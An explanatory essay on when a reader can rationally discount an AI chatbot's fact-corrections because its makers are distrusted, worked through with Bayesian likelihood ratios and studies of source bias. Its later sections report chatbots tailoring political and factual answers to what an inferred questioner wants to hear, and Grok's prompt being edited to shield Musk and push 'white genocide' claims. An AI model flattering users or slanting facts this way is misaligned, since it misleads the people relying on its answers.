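# When it is rational to discount an AI's fact-corrections because its makers are distrusted

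## What makes an AI's correction evidence at all?

An AI fact-correction is a statement by an AI system, usually a chatbot, that a claim someone believes or is reading is false. People ask for such corrections on health, wars and, very often, politics, where many of them also suspect that the companies behind the systems take sides. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how much doubts about a human witness should weaken the effect of what the witness says, and suspicion of AI companies raises the same question about their systems.

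A few weeks before an election, a reader sees a post claiming that a senator missed more than half of last year's votes. She dislikes the senator and finds the claim likely. She asks a chatbot whether the post is true, and it answers that the post is false. But she thinks the company that built the chatbot favours the senator's party. She could lower her confidence in the post, leave it unchanged, or raise it because she takes the denial as a sign that the post is true. Which response is reasonable depends on what she believes about the chatbot, and she can work it out with elementary probability theory.

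### How AI corrections reach people

The reader in the example used the most private channel, a conversation with a chatbot. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. News is a less common use. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and a third of those users asked them to judge how reliable a news source was.

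Other corrections appear in public, under the disputed post. On the social network X, anyone can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, in a reply and ask "is this true?". Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and classed 17.8% of the requests as attempts to verify something. Grok's median response time was under three minutes, and the median reply drew only 44 views, so the correction mostly reached the person who had asked for it. That person often had little evidence besides Grok's word. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers to verification requests from January and February 2026 named a source or gave a link.

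A slower channel is Community Notes, the short annotations that X displays beneath misleading posts. Volunteers once wrote all of them, but since September 2025 AI programs have also been able to propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single program wrote 52% of the notes that X showed widely in June 2026. That program comes from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Human raters still decide which notes appear, under a scoring rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Suspicion of the company therefore applies most directly to the chatbot and the reply bot, whose verdicts nobody checks before readers see them.

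### From correction to changed belief

The reader's prior is the probability she gives the claim before she hears the correction, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Suppose her prior is 0.7. Her prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, which is 0.7 to 0.3, or 7 to 3.

What the correction adds is a single number, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the correction is if the claim is false than if it is true. Suppose the chatbot is unbiased and its accuracy, written q, is 0.95 on true and false claims alike. If the claim is false, the chatbot returns "false" with probability 0.95. If the claim is true, it returns "false" by mistake with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs such updates, then gives

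posterior odds = prior odds ÷ likelihood ratio = (7/3) ÷ 19 = 7/57,

which is a probability of 7/64, or about 0.11. The reader should go from thinking the post probably true to thinking it probably false.

Counting posts gives the same answer. Of 1,000 posts that look as plausible to her as this one, 700 are true and 300 are false. The chatbot rejects 285 of the false posts and wrongly rejects 35 of the true ones. Her post is one of those 320 rejected posts, so the probability that it is true is 35/320, or about 0.11.

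A correction is evidence against a claim exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning that the AI is more likely to issue it if the claim is false than if the claim is true. A chatbot that called every political post false would catch every false post, but its corrections would not be evidence, because it would have said the same thing if the posts were true. Grok does not do this. Wack and Warren found that it judged 51.4% of posts to be true among the 19,042 on which it gave a clear verdict. This rules out automatic denial but little else, since choosing verdicts by coin flip would produce roughly the same split.

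The weight of a correction also depends much more on how often the chatbot rejects true claims than on how often it misses false ones. If it rejects 95% of false claims and 5% of true ones, the likelihood ratio is 19. Rejecting only 90% of false claims would lower the ratio to 18, while rejecting 10% of true claims would halve it to 9.5. Someone who suspects a chatbot of denying inconvenient truths is worried about this second kind of error.

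Community Notes can be informative even though X displays only notes that flag a post as misleading, never notes that vouch for one. They differ from the chatbot that always denies because most posts carry no note. Wack and Warren report that, of the questioned posts Grok had judged accurate, fewer than 2% displayed a note calling them misleading. If Grok's judgments were right, notes are rare on true posts, and that rarity would make a displayed note evidence that a post is misleading.

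The likelihood ratio measures a correction's evidential weight, which is how much the correction justifies changing a belief. A reader who doubts the chatbot can discount the correction (change their belief less than it would otherwise justify), ignore it, or reverse it (become more confident in the claim it disputes). Each response amounts to using a different likelihood ratio. The figures of 3 and 1/2 below are only illustrations.

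| Response to the correction | Likelihood ratio | Posterior if prior is 0.5 | Posterior if prior is 0.7 | Posterior if prior is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 19 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Discounting | 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Ignoring | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Reversing | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.995 |

The last column shows why a person's conclusion alone is a poor guide to how much they trust the AI. Someone who began at 0.99 and gave the correction its full weight still believes the claim, at 0.84. An onlooker may mistake the effect of this strong prior for stubborn distrust of the AI.

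### Mistakes, bias and lies

People who doubt a chatbot's corrections may have any of three complaints in mind: it makes mistakes, it is biased, or it lies.

Examples of AI models getting facts wrong are easy to find. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several models about fake content and false claims in circulation, and more than one repeated the misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published on the subject. McQue reports that chatbots have also been getting facts about voting wrong, while millions of Americans use them for election information. However, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so more reliably than search engines.

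None of these findings can serve directly as the value of q in the worked example, because accuracy depends on the kind of question and on who marks the answers. Wack and Warren cite a comparison by Renault and colleagues on 188 posts, in which an older model, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

Bias is a tendency to give the verdict that suits one side whether or not it is true. The psychologists Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separated it from expertise, which they defined as the perceived correlation between a source's reports and what later checks reveal. They described bias as shifting the expected difference between the report and the truth, and compared expertise to the slope of a regression line and bias to its intercept. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased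 but tracks weight perfectly, so its owner can subtract two. A listener can't correct true-or-false verdicts this way, because bias adds wrong denials of one side's claims and wrong approvals of the other's, and the listener usually cannot tell which verdicts it has changed.

In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, *trustworthiness* concerns whether a source might deceive on purpose, whereas a biased source has a skewed perspective and may report it in good faith. People do make this distinction. In an experiment that Science 2.0 described, participants read about a man named Roger who recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu. Those who learned that he had once worked there thought him biased and found his recommendation less credible, but they still rated him trustworthy, expert and likable.

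The same distinction applies to disputes over AI. In mid-2025 a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, and Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, replied that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media", as The Independent reported. Whether or not he was right, Musk was alleging that Grok had absorbed bias from its sources, not that anyone had lied. An episode from February 2025 comes closer to the third complaint. According to PolitiFact, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's responses about people who spread misinformation so that it would not name Musk. It is hard to say whether a chatbot can intend to deceive, but the accusation does not depend on that, because the people who write its instructions can.

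The complaints call for different responses:

- Mistakes call for an even discount, sized by the error rate on that kind of question and applied to welcome and unwelcome verdicts alike.
- Bias calls for a lopsided discount, which falls on verdicts that help the favoured side and spares verdicts that hurt it.
- Lies call for asking what the speaker wants the listener to believe, since a liar may know the answer perfectly well and a good record on other subjects is then little protection.

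Whether a listener should ignore a suspected liar or believe the opposite depends on what "unreliable" means, and formal models define it differently. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) compare two in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In the model of the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source's report has no systematic connection with the world, as if the source had flipped a coin. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the listener should ignore the report. The model of Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere also allows for a source whose reports run against the truth, which Collins and colleagues call "anti-reliable". Their example is a used-car dealer whose praise for one car is a reason to prefer the other. A listener who knows that a source is anti-reliable should believe the opposite of what it reports, and can learn as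 much from a perfectly consistent liar as from an honest expert.

That is a demanding condition, though. The reader with the senator's post would have to think the chatbot is *more* likely to deny the claim when it is true than when it is false. If she believes it would deny the claim either way, she has a reason to ignore the denial, but not to treat it as confirmation.

### Trust and evidential weight

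Surveys usually ask whether people trust AI, which is different from asking how much weight they give its corrections. Trust is an attitude towards a source. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, which presents a questionnaire on the trustworthiness of experts, defines trust by the trusting person's dependence on someone else, combined with vulnerability to risk. Evidential weight is how much a particular statement counts as evidence on a particular question.

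How much a person trusts a source can differ from how much weight she gives its factual claims. She may trust an old friend with her house keys but give his opinion on tax law a likelihood ratio of 1. She may also thoroughly distrust an AI company and refuse to give it her medical records, yet give its chatbot's correction about the boiling point of ethanol nearly full weight, because she can think of no reason why the company would want to mislead her about that. A single grade of trust cannot describe a source whose claims deserve a ratio of 19 on chemistry and 2 on a senator.

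The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use AI chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't use them. These figures alone are also not enough to establish how far a correction does or should change the beliefs of someone in either group. People can use a source without thinking it dependable. About half of the Americans who get news from chatbots told Pew Research Center that they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate. Someone who keeps using a chatbot despite this may be careless, or may be giving each answer modest weight.

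### What "rational" means here

A person's response to a correction is rational, in the sense used here, if her change from prior to posterior matches the likelihood ratio implied by her own beliefs about the source. This standard does not assess whether her starting beliefs were sensible or whether her final beliefs are true. Collins and colleagues state explicitly that Bayes' rule specifies how to revise beliefs about a claim and its source, but not how reliable to consider the source at the outset.

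This means that a reader who accepted a wild theory about an AI company on a friend's word, and who then discounts its chatbot's corrections by exactly as much as the theory implies, is updating rationally. Any mistake came earlier, when she accepted the theory. A reader can also reason correctly and end up with a false belief, as did anyone who stopped believing one of the 35 true posts that the chatbot wrongly rejected in the head count above.

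Suppose someone dismisses a chatbot's correction simply because it is unwelcome, and the chatbot happens to be wrong. He keeps a true belief, but the dismissal was still irrational because nothing he believed about the chatbot supported it. If he had already believed that the chatbot was biased against claims like his, the dismissal might have been wholly or partly justified, depending on how probable he thought the bias was.

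## How much should suspected bias lower the weight of a correction?

To weigh a chatbot's correction, a reader who suspects bias has to estimate how probable the bias is and which way it would push the verdict on this particular claim. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) includes both in a Bayesian model of how people learn from political sources. Earlier models covered sources that make mistakes and sources that lie, but partisans behave like neither. Young and de-Wit give the example of a politician who repeatedly defends party policies that the listener knows were disastrous. If the listener concludes that the politician is usually wrong or usually lying, she should expect the politician to call a successful party policy a failure, even though we would expect a partisan to praise it.

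### Deriving the likelihood ratio

On any given claim, a source in this model is either biased or impartial. A biased source ignores the facts and gives the verdict that suits its side. An impartial source is either an expert, who reports the truth, or a non-expert, who answers at random. The listener does not know which kind she is dealing with, so she works with probabilities. For the reader with the post about the senator, three of them matter:

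- b is the probability that the chatbot is biased on the claim at hand.
- a is the probability that the bias, if there is any, runs against the claim.
- q is, as before, the chatbot's accuracy if it is unbiased.

Young and de-Wit use "expertise" instead of accuracy. Expertise, e, is the probability that an impartial source is an expert. Experts are always right, and non-experts guess and are right half the time, so accuracy is q = e + (1 − e)/2 = (1 + e)/2. An expertise of 0.9 corresponds to the accuracy of 0.95 in the worked examples. An expertise of zero corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss and is the lowest accuracy an impartial source can have in this model.

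The variable *a* depends on which side the source leans towards and which side the claim leans towards. A claim leans towards a side if its truth would help that side. The post about missed votes would hurt the senator's party, so a biased chatbot that favours the party would reject it. If the reader is certain of both leanings, *a* is 1. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a biased chatbot would favour the other party, *a* is 0.8.

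Suppose the post is false. The chatbot can then return "false" in two ways: it is unbiased and right, with probability (1 − b)q, or it is biased against the post, with probability ba. Now suppose the post is true. The chatbot can return "false" because it is unbiased and mistaken, with probability (1 − b)(1 − q), or because it is biased against the post, again with probability ba. Dividing the total for a false post by the total for a true one gives

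likelihood ratio = [(1 − b)q + ba] / [(1 − b)(1 − q) + ba].

The term ba, which appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, stands for denials the chatbot would have issued whatever the facts were. Adding the same amount to both parts of a fraction larger than 1 pulls it towards 1, which is how suspected bias lowers a correction's weight.

### What different degrees of suspicion justify

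If the reader is sure of the direction (a = 1) and puts the probability of bias at 0.1, the ratio is (0.855 + 0.1) / (0.045 + 0.1), or about 6.6. The table gives the results for other suspicions, all with an accuracy of 0.95 and a prior of 0.7.

| What the reader suspects | b | a | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | any | 19 | 0.11 |
| Slight chance of bias against the claim | 0.1 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.26 |
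| Moderate chance of bias against the claim | 0.3 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Probable bias against the claim | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| Certain bias against the claim | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Probable bias, direction unknown | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.52 |
| Probable bias, almost certainly for the claim | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.30 |
| Probable bias, certainly for the claim | 0.6 | 0 | 19 | 0.11 |

The ratio falls fastest when suspicion is low. A 5% chance of bias against the claim cuts it from 19 to 9.8. An unbiased chatbot rejects only one true post in twenty, so even rare bias adds many wrong denials by comparison. Past b = 0.6, the correction already carries so little weight that further suspicion can reduce it only slightly.

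Suspected bias changes the reader's belief less than it changes the ratio. With b at 0.1, the ratio falls by about two thirds, but her belief in the post should still drop from 0.7 to 0.26, which makes the post probably false. She should still think it more likely true than false only if b is above roughly 0.38. To justify dismissing a correction, a reader usually needs a much stronger suspicion than "it might be biased" expresses.

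For a single correction, it doesn't matter whether b = 0.6 means that the reader is 60% sure the chatbot always takes sides on such posts, or quite sure that it does so on 60% of them. Either way, if 700 of 1,000 similar posts are true, the chatbot rejects on average 434 of the true posts and 294 of the false ones. A rejected post is therefore true with probability 434/728, or about 0.60.

Suspicion also limits how much weight greater accuracy can add to a correction. If a chatbot never errs when unbiased (q = 1) and the reader is sure of the direction of any bias, the formula reduces to 1/b. At b = 0.6 that is 1.67, barely more than the 1.6 she already grants at an accuracy of 0.95. For a reader with no suspicion, improving accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the ratio from 19 to 99.

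### Corrections that go against the suspected bias

In the last row of the table, the reader thinks bias more likely than not but still gives the correction its full weight, because the correction goes against the suspected bias. Suppose she asks the same chatbot about a post claiming that the senator's opponent took bribes. This claim suits the senator's party, so a biased chatbot would confirm it. If the chatbot returns "false", bias cannot be the explanation, and her suspicion gives her no reason to discount the correction. In the formula, a is 0, so the term ba vanishes, (1 − b) cancels, and q/(1 − q) = 19 remains, whatever the value of b.

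In this model, a denial that goes against a chatbot's suspected bias gets full weight, exactly as much as a denial from a chatbot that nobody suspects.

To give a correction full weight, the reader must also be nearly certain which way the bias runs. If she allows a 10% chance that it runs the other way, the ratio drops from 19 to 5.5. If she has no idea which side the chatbot favours, it drops to 2.1 for every political correction. A reader who vaguely believes "they're all biased" therefore loses more information than one who is sure the chatbot favours a particular party, because the second reader can still give full weight to corrections that hurt that party.

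The formula is undefined when the reader is certain both that the chatbot is biased (b = 1) and that it favours the claim (a = 0). If she is right, the chatbot could not have called the claim false, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. Once it has called the claim false, she has to give up one of the two certainties. Young and de-Wit avoided most such cases in their experiments by treating answers of 0% and 100% as 1% and 99%, reasoning that few people mean to express a certainty that no evidence could change.

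### Why bias alone never justifies reversing

The likelihood ratio's numerator minus its denominator is (1 − b)(2q − 1), which is never negative because q is at least 0.5. The ratio therefore never falls below 1, and it equals 1 only if the reader is certain that the chatbot is biased or if its unbiased verdicts are no more accurate than chance. Suspicion of bias can thus justify, at most, ignoring a correction. A reader who becomes more confident in the post because a partisan chatbot denied it is either making a mistake or relying on some other belief about the chatbot.

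For a correction to raise the reader's belief in a post, she must think the chatbot is more likely to answer "false" when the post is true than when it is false. She could think this if she suspects it of lying, as in the Trustworthiness-and-Expertise model, which Young and de-Wit contrast with their own. In that model, an untrustworthy source asserts the opposite of what it believes. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the chatbot is such a liar, and that its own view of the facts is accurate 95% of the time. The probability that it answers "false" is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41 if the post is false, and 0.59 if the post is true. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.69, so her belief in the post should rise from 0.70 to 0.77. If she had instead thought there was a 60% chance that the chatbot was biased, her belief should have fallen to 0.60.

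Olsson and Angere's model permits reversal by a different route. The listener spreads her belief over every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, and should reverse when the average reliability drops below one half. In Bovens and Hartmann's model the worst source is a coin flipper, so a listener never has grounds to reverse. As Collins and colleagues note, the coin may also be weighted towards "true" or "false", which makes an unreliable source look much like a biased one. Young and de-Wit add the rule that this weighting changes from claim to claim, depending on whom the claim would help.

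The makers' politics are not a good reason to suspect a chatbot of lying consistently. A consistent liar would confirm false accusations against the senator as readily as it denied true ones, so makers who wanted to help the senator would be unlikely to build one. A reader who wants to believe the opposite of a correction for partisan reasons has to assume that the makers interfere only when the truth would damage the senator.

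Suppose she is certain that the chatbot denies every post that is both damaging and true, and is honest about all others. It then returns "false" for 100% of the true posts and 95% of the false ones. The ratio is 0.95, so a denial should raise her belief in the post only from 0.70 to 0.71. The change is small because an honest chatbot already denies nearly all false posts, so a post being true can make a denial only slightly more likely. A denial is much stronger evidence that a rumour is true when it comes from a press officer who ignores false rumours and denies only true ones than when it comes from a chatbot that answers whenever someone asks.

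### How closely people follow the model

Young and de-Wit tested their model in two online experiments with British participants. In the first, 145 people read six short dialogues set in an imaginary Western democracy. Anne doesn't know whether a new government policy is good, and James passes on a claim that it will be really beneficial or really damaging and tells her who made it. His source was either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and backed the government, the opposition or neither. Participants first rated each source's bias, leaning and expertise, and later judged what Anne should believe about the policy. Young and de-Wit put each person's own ratings into the model and compared the results with that person's judgements, without tuning anything to improve the fit.

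The model's predictions correlated with individual judgements at 0.61 and accounted for 95% of the variance in average judgements across the experiment's twelve conditions. The 95% figure is much higher because averaging removes individual noise, so it is a poor guide to how well the model predicts any one person's judgement. As the model predicts, participants found sources who spoke against their own side more persuasive. Models that include only general unreliability or lying cannot produce this pattern, because they contain no information about who benefits from a claim.

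Participants gave more weight than the model predicted to expertise and to statements against a source's own side, and less to neutrality. In one condition, a construction worker who normally supported the government but called its policy damaging persuaded them more than a neutral construction worker did. Young and de-Wit suspect that noise in the predictions explains the mismatch. People may also take a reluctant admission as a sign of unusually strong evidence. The model can't account for that because, in the model, biased sources ignore evidence.

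Young and de-Wit excluded 79 of their 224 recruits, most of them for misremembering what the source had said or who it was. When they put back the people who had failed only these memory checks, the correlation fell to 0.54. Careful readers follow the model somewhat better than careless ones, so the model may describe people less well when they have only skimmed a chatbot's reply.

In their preregistered second experiment, Young and de-Wit let 724 participants form their own view of the source. Participants first learned from a report by neutral experts how a tax policy had turned out, or that the evidence was unclear. They then saw a newspaper, the *Enquirer*, call the same policy a triumph or a disaster. Finally, they saw the newspaper's headline on a crime policy about which they had no other evidence, and judged what a character called Rob should now believe.

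For belief about the crime policy, the model's predictions correlated with participants' judgements at 0.51 and accounted for 88% of the variance in the average judgements. A newspaper that had praised one policy and condemned the other was more persuasive on the second than a newspaper that took the same line on both. The difference was about 11 points on a 100-point scale, while the model had predicted 3. Participants were expected to give the crime headline more weight when the tax headline had matched the experts' findings, but this effect was not statistically significant. The model was much worse at predicting how biased participants would come to think the newspaper was, with a correlation of 0.16.

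Both experiments asked what a fictional character should believe about a fictional country. Young and de-Wit chose this set-up to keep real party loyalties from affecting the answers, and say that tests with real politics should follow. Their results are good evidence that people understand how suspected bias ought to affect the weight of a statement. They don't show whether the same people reason this way when a chatbot denies a post about a senator they strongly dislike, because the experiments had no AI source and participants had nothing at stake.

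### Evidence that people reverse

Other experiments suggest that people sometimes discount a claim more than suspicion of bias would justify. Collins and colleagues asked 99 people, recruited largely through Lund University mailing lists, to rate how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then to rate it again after learning who was making it. Ratings rose by an average of 1.84 points when the speaker was reliable and fell by 0.72 when the speaker was unreliable. When 79 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, did nearly the same task, ratings rose by 2.23 for reliable speakers and fell by 1.73 for unreliable ones. Collins and colleagues count the falls in favour of Olsson and Angere's model, since under Bovens and Hartmann's model an unreliable source should have left the ratings unchanged.

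It is less clear that the participants had good reason to reverse. In the list Collins and colleagues published with an earlier version of the work, the unreliable speakers included an oven seller on commission and a five-year-old with a toy weather station. Neither has any obvious tendency to assert falsehoods. The seller would praise the oven whether or not it was good, and the child's temperature reading is noise, so both claims should get a likelihood ratio close to 1.

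The participants may have overreacted, or their ratings may have captured something other than probability. They were asked how "convincing" the claim was, and people may give a claim with no named speaker some credit that they withdraw when they learn a five-year-old made it. A third experiment, with 416 participants, did not resolve the matter. People found a speaker's neutral claim less convincing if the speaker had just said something implausible rather than something plausible. But the comparison with a group that heard only the neutral claim was too uncertain to show whether anyone had treated the speaker as anti-reliable.

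The best-known case of a correction appearing to backfire on a real political issue concerns climate change. *Rational Irrationality* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2016) surveyed people in the United States and Australia and showed some of them a message that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming. The message corrects anyone who believes humans are not the cause. Australians became more accepting of human-caused warming, most of all those who favoured free markets. In the United States, strong supporters of unregulated markets who saw the message were less accepting than those who did not.

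To explain the difference, Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a Bayesian network to the answers of 325 Americans and 400 Australians. The network linked free-market support, trust in climate scientists, belief in human-caused warming and the perceived scientific consensus. They highlight the fitted probability that a consensus would exist if human-caused warming were false and climate scientists were untrustworthy. This probability was 0.84 for the American sample and 0.48 for the Australian one. They interpret the American figure as an expectation that scientists would collude to manufacture a consensus or fall into groupthink.

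That expectation cannot produce a reversal by itself. Someone who thinks scientists would proclaim a consensus whatever the facts should also expect one if warming is real, and that kind of bias justifies ignoring the message. The reversal also depends on the probability, in the fitted network, that distrusted scientists would reach a consensus if warming were real. For the Americans this was only 0.04, compared with 0.84 if warming were not real, so the correction had a likelihood ratio of about 0.05. For distrustful Australians those probabilities were 0.94 and 0.48, a ratio of about 2, which is ordinary discounting.

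Recalculating with the American numbers shows how much the result depends on the 0.04. For a person with the greatest possible support for free markets, the message lowers belief in human-caused warming from 0.18 to about 0.08 in the fitted network. If the 0.04 alone is changed to 0.84, belief rises to 0.22. Yet the 0.04 is the less secure of the two numbers. It applies when scientists are untrustworthy and warming is real, and few people believe both, so there is little data to estimate it from. Collusion and groupthink do not explain the low figure either.

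The experimental result was fragile. Cook and Lewandowsky compared people who had seen the message with people who had not, rather than following the same people from before the message to after it. They also tested whether free-market support changed the message's effect differently in the two countries. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance for belief in human-caused warming (p = 0.06), and narrowly passed it for a related question about how much humans had contributed (p = 0.04). They attribute the reversal to a small number of American conservatives, and leave open whether expecting a manufactured consensus could be considered rational.

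Later studies have not reproduced the reversal. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) gave a consensus message to some of their 714 American participants and found no sign that free-market support changed its effect on belief in human-caused warming. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the 2016 result and that firm conclusions are difficult to draw. The test was not an exact repeat, because everyone in the groups they compared also read a news article that gave climate contrarians equal space. As in the 2016 study, the message reduced trust in climate scientists among strong free-market supporters, so distrust can evidently grow without lowering belief in human-caused warming.

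*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) was a far larger test, with 10,527 participants recruited online. Participants with little trust in climate scientists raised their estimates of the scientific consensus more than trusting participants did, apparently because they had started further below the true figure. This is limited evidence against reversal, because the comparison concerned what people thought scientists believe. Cook and Lewandowsky's American free-market supporters had also accepted that scientists agree, and had reversed only on whether the scientists were right. Većkalov and colleagues offer less direct evidence on that question. People who began with the lowest estimates of the consensus, a group in which distrust was more common, also showed a larger increase in belief that climate change is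 real. If many of them had been treating climate scientists as anti-reliable, their belief should have fallen.

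## What grounds are there for suspecting an AI's makers?

The worked examples assumed values for b and a. A real reader has to estimate them, and her discount is only as good as the evidence behind her estimates. There is now plenty of evidence about makers' power over their chatbots, their reasons to use it, and the political lean of the answers, but very little of it measures b itself.

### How b could be measured

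Suppose researchers collected true political claims, some that would hurt the side a chatbot supposedly favours and some that would help it. In Young and de-Wit's model, the chatbot denies a harmful one with probability (1 − b)(1 − q) + b and a helpful one with probability (1 − b)(1 − q), so the two denial rates differ by exactly b. If b were 0.1 and q were 0.95, the chatbot would deny 14.5% of the harmful truths and 4.5% of the helpful ones. The gap would be the same for false claims.

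Overall totals cannot reveal this gap. When Wack and Warren used verdicts from Perplexity, a rival AI search engine, as the reference, 50.2% of posts were judged true, close to Grok's 51.4%. The totals could be this similar even if one system wrongly rejected true claims that hurt the left and the other did so with true claims that hurt the right.

A chatbot's accuracy does limit b. On a set of claims balanced between the parties and between true and false, a verdict that ignores the facts is wrong half the time, so b can't exceed twice the chatbot's error rate. If a chatbot gets 90% of such claims right, b is at most 0.2.

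### What makers can do

A chatbot's maker writes its system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and can change its political answers overnight by editing a few lines. Someone did this to Grok at least twice in 2025. The February edit kept it from naming Musk as a spreader of misinformation. After the May edit, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

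Grok's maker, then called xAI, said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI promised new checks on its employees. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for the February incident, and that Grok's system prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

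Either someone inside the company could steer Grok against company policy, as xAI says, or the steering was company policy. In both cases, a careful reader can't set b for Grok at zero. Both edits were clumsy enough for users to notice, but a subtle instruction to go easy on one senator might go unnoticed for months, so the short list of known cases is weak evidence that steering is rare. Publishing the prompts helps, but bias can also be introduced during training, and outsiders can't detect that by reading the prompts.

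### What makers might want

Every company that runs a chatbot can edit its prompt, so that ability alone is no reason to suspect one maker more than another, but a maker's motives might be. Musk has complained for years about left-wing bias in AI, which he blames on "woke" training data, and he has publicly rebuked Grok for an answer he disliked. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) also points to growing campaign donations by AI companies and their executives, which have helped inspire a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers.

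A donation shows that a company cares who wins. It is much weaker evidence of how the company's chatbot will judge a post about a senator's attendance, since the company may only want friendly regulators and would risk losing half its customers if it were caught slanting the chatbot's answers. Executives can also have connections to both parties. In an experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison tried to suggest that ChatGPT favoured the other party by showing Democrats a picture of Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, with Donald Trump, and showing Republicans a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi.

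Companies that want US federal contracts also have a commercial reason not to look left-wing. In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and in December Reuters reported that companies selling AI to the government would have to measure their products' political bias. People on the left may fear that these companies will overcorrect. The order is evidence of what the administration believes rather than of how chatbots behave, but people on the right may take it as confirmation that the bias was real.

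The order had not obviously reversed the lean by May 2026, when the start-up Forum AI published an audit of four chatbots. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so these results depend on that model's standard of neutrality.

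### How far the answers lean

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers for partisan slant, which produced 180,126 judgements. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Participants found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

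Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left lean, so Republican hostility to technology companies cannot explain it. But most of the study's questions concerned trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle. The researchers also told Fox Business that they were assessing how users perceive slant, not what motivates the companies (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

Models show the same lean on questionnaires, but it shifts easily depending on who claims to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 1,540 questions from Pew surveys of the American public. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the questions. On 500 of the most partisan questions, the share was 70% to 77%, but it fell to between 14% and 43% when the questioner claimed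 to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. The models seem to have assumed that an unidentified questioner wanted left-wing answers. When asked which answer that person hoped to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

This complicates the estimate of a. If the reader's wording reveals that she dislikes the senator, the chatbot may lean towards telling her that the post is true. A denial would then go against its bias and deserve more weight than she thinks. Factual answers can also shift with the audience. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used questions such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, and found that two models gave liberal answers more often to users who seemed to be women than to men, and conservative answers more often to older users. The facts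 do not depend on who is asking, so at least some of these answers must have been wrong.

A single left-right score also hides large differences between topics. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' overall lean was small because their extreme views on particular topics offset one another. A chatbot with a mild average lean could therefore still have a high b on one issue.

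An AI's makers may not have intended its political lean. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined reward models, programs that score answers during training so that a chatbot learns to produce better ones. The researchers trained reward models to prefer true statements, using data from which they had removed openly political content. The resulting models still usually scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones, in 11 cases out of 12. This weakens the accusation that companies bias their AIs on purpose, but not the case for discounting the AIs' corrections, because b measures how often bias determines a verdict, whatever the cause of the bias.

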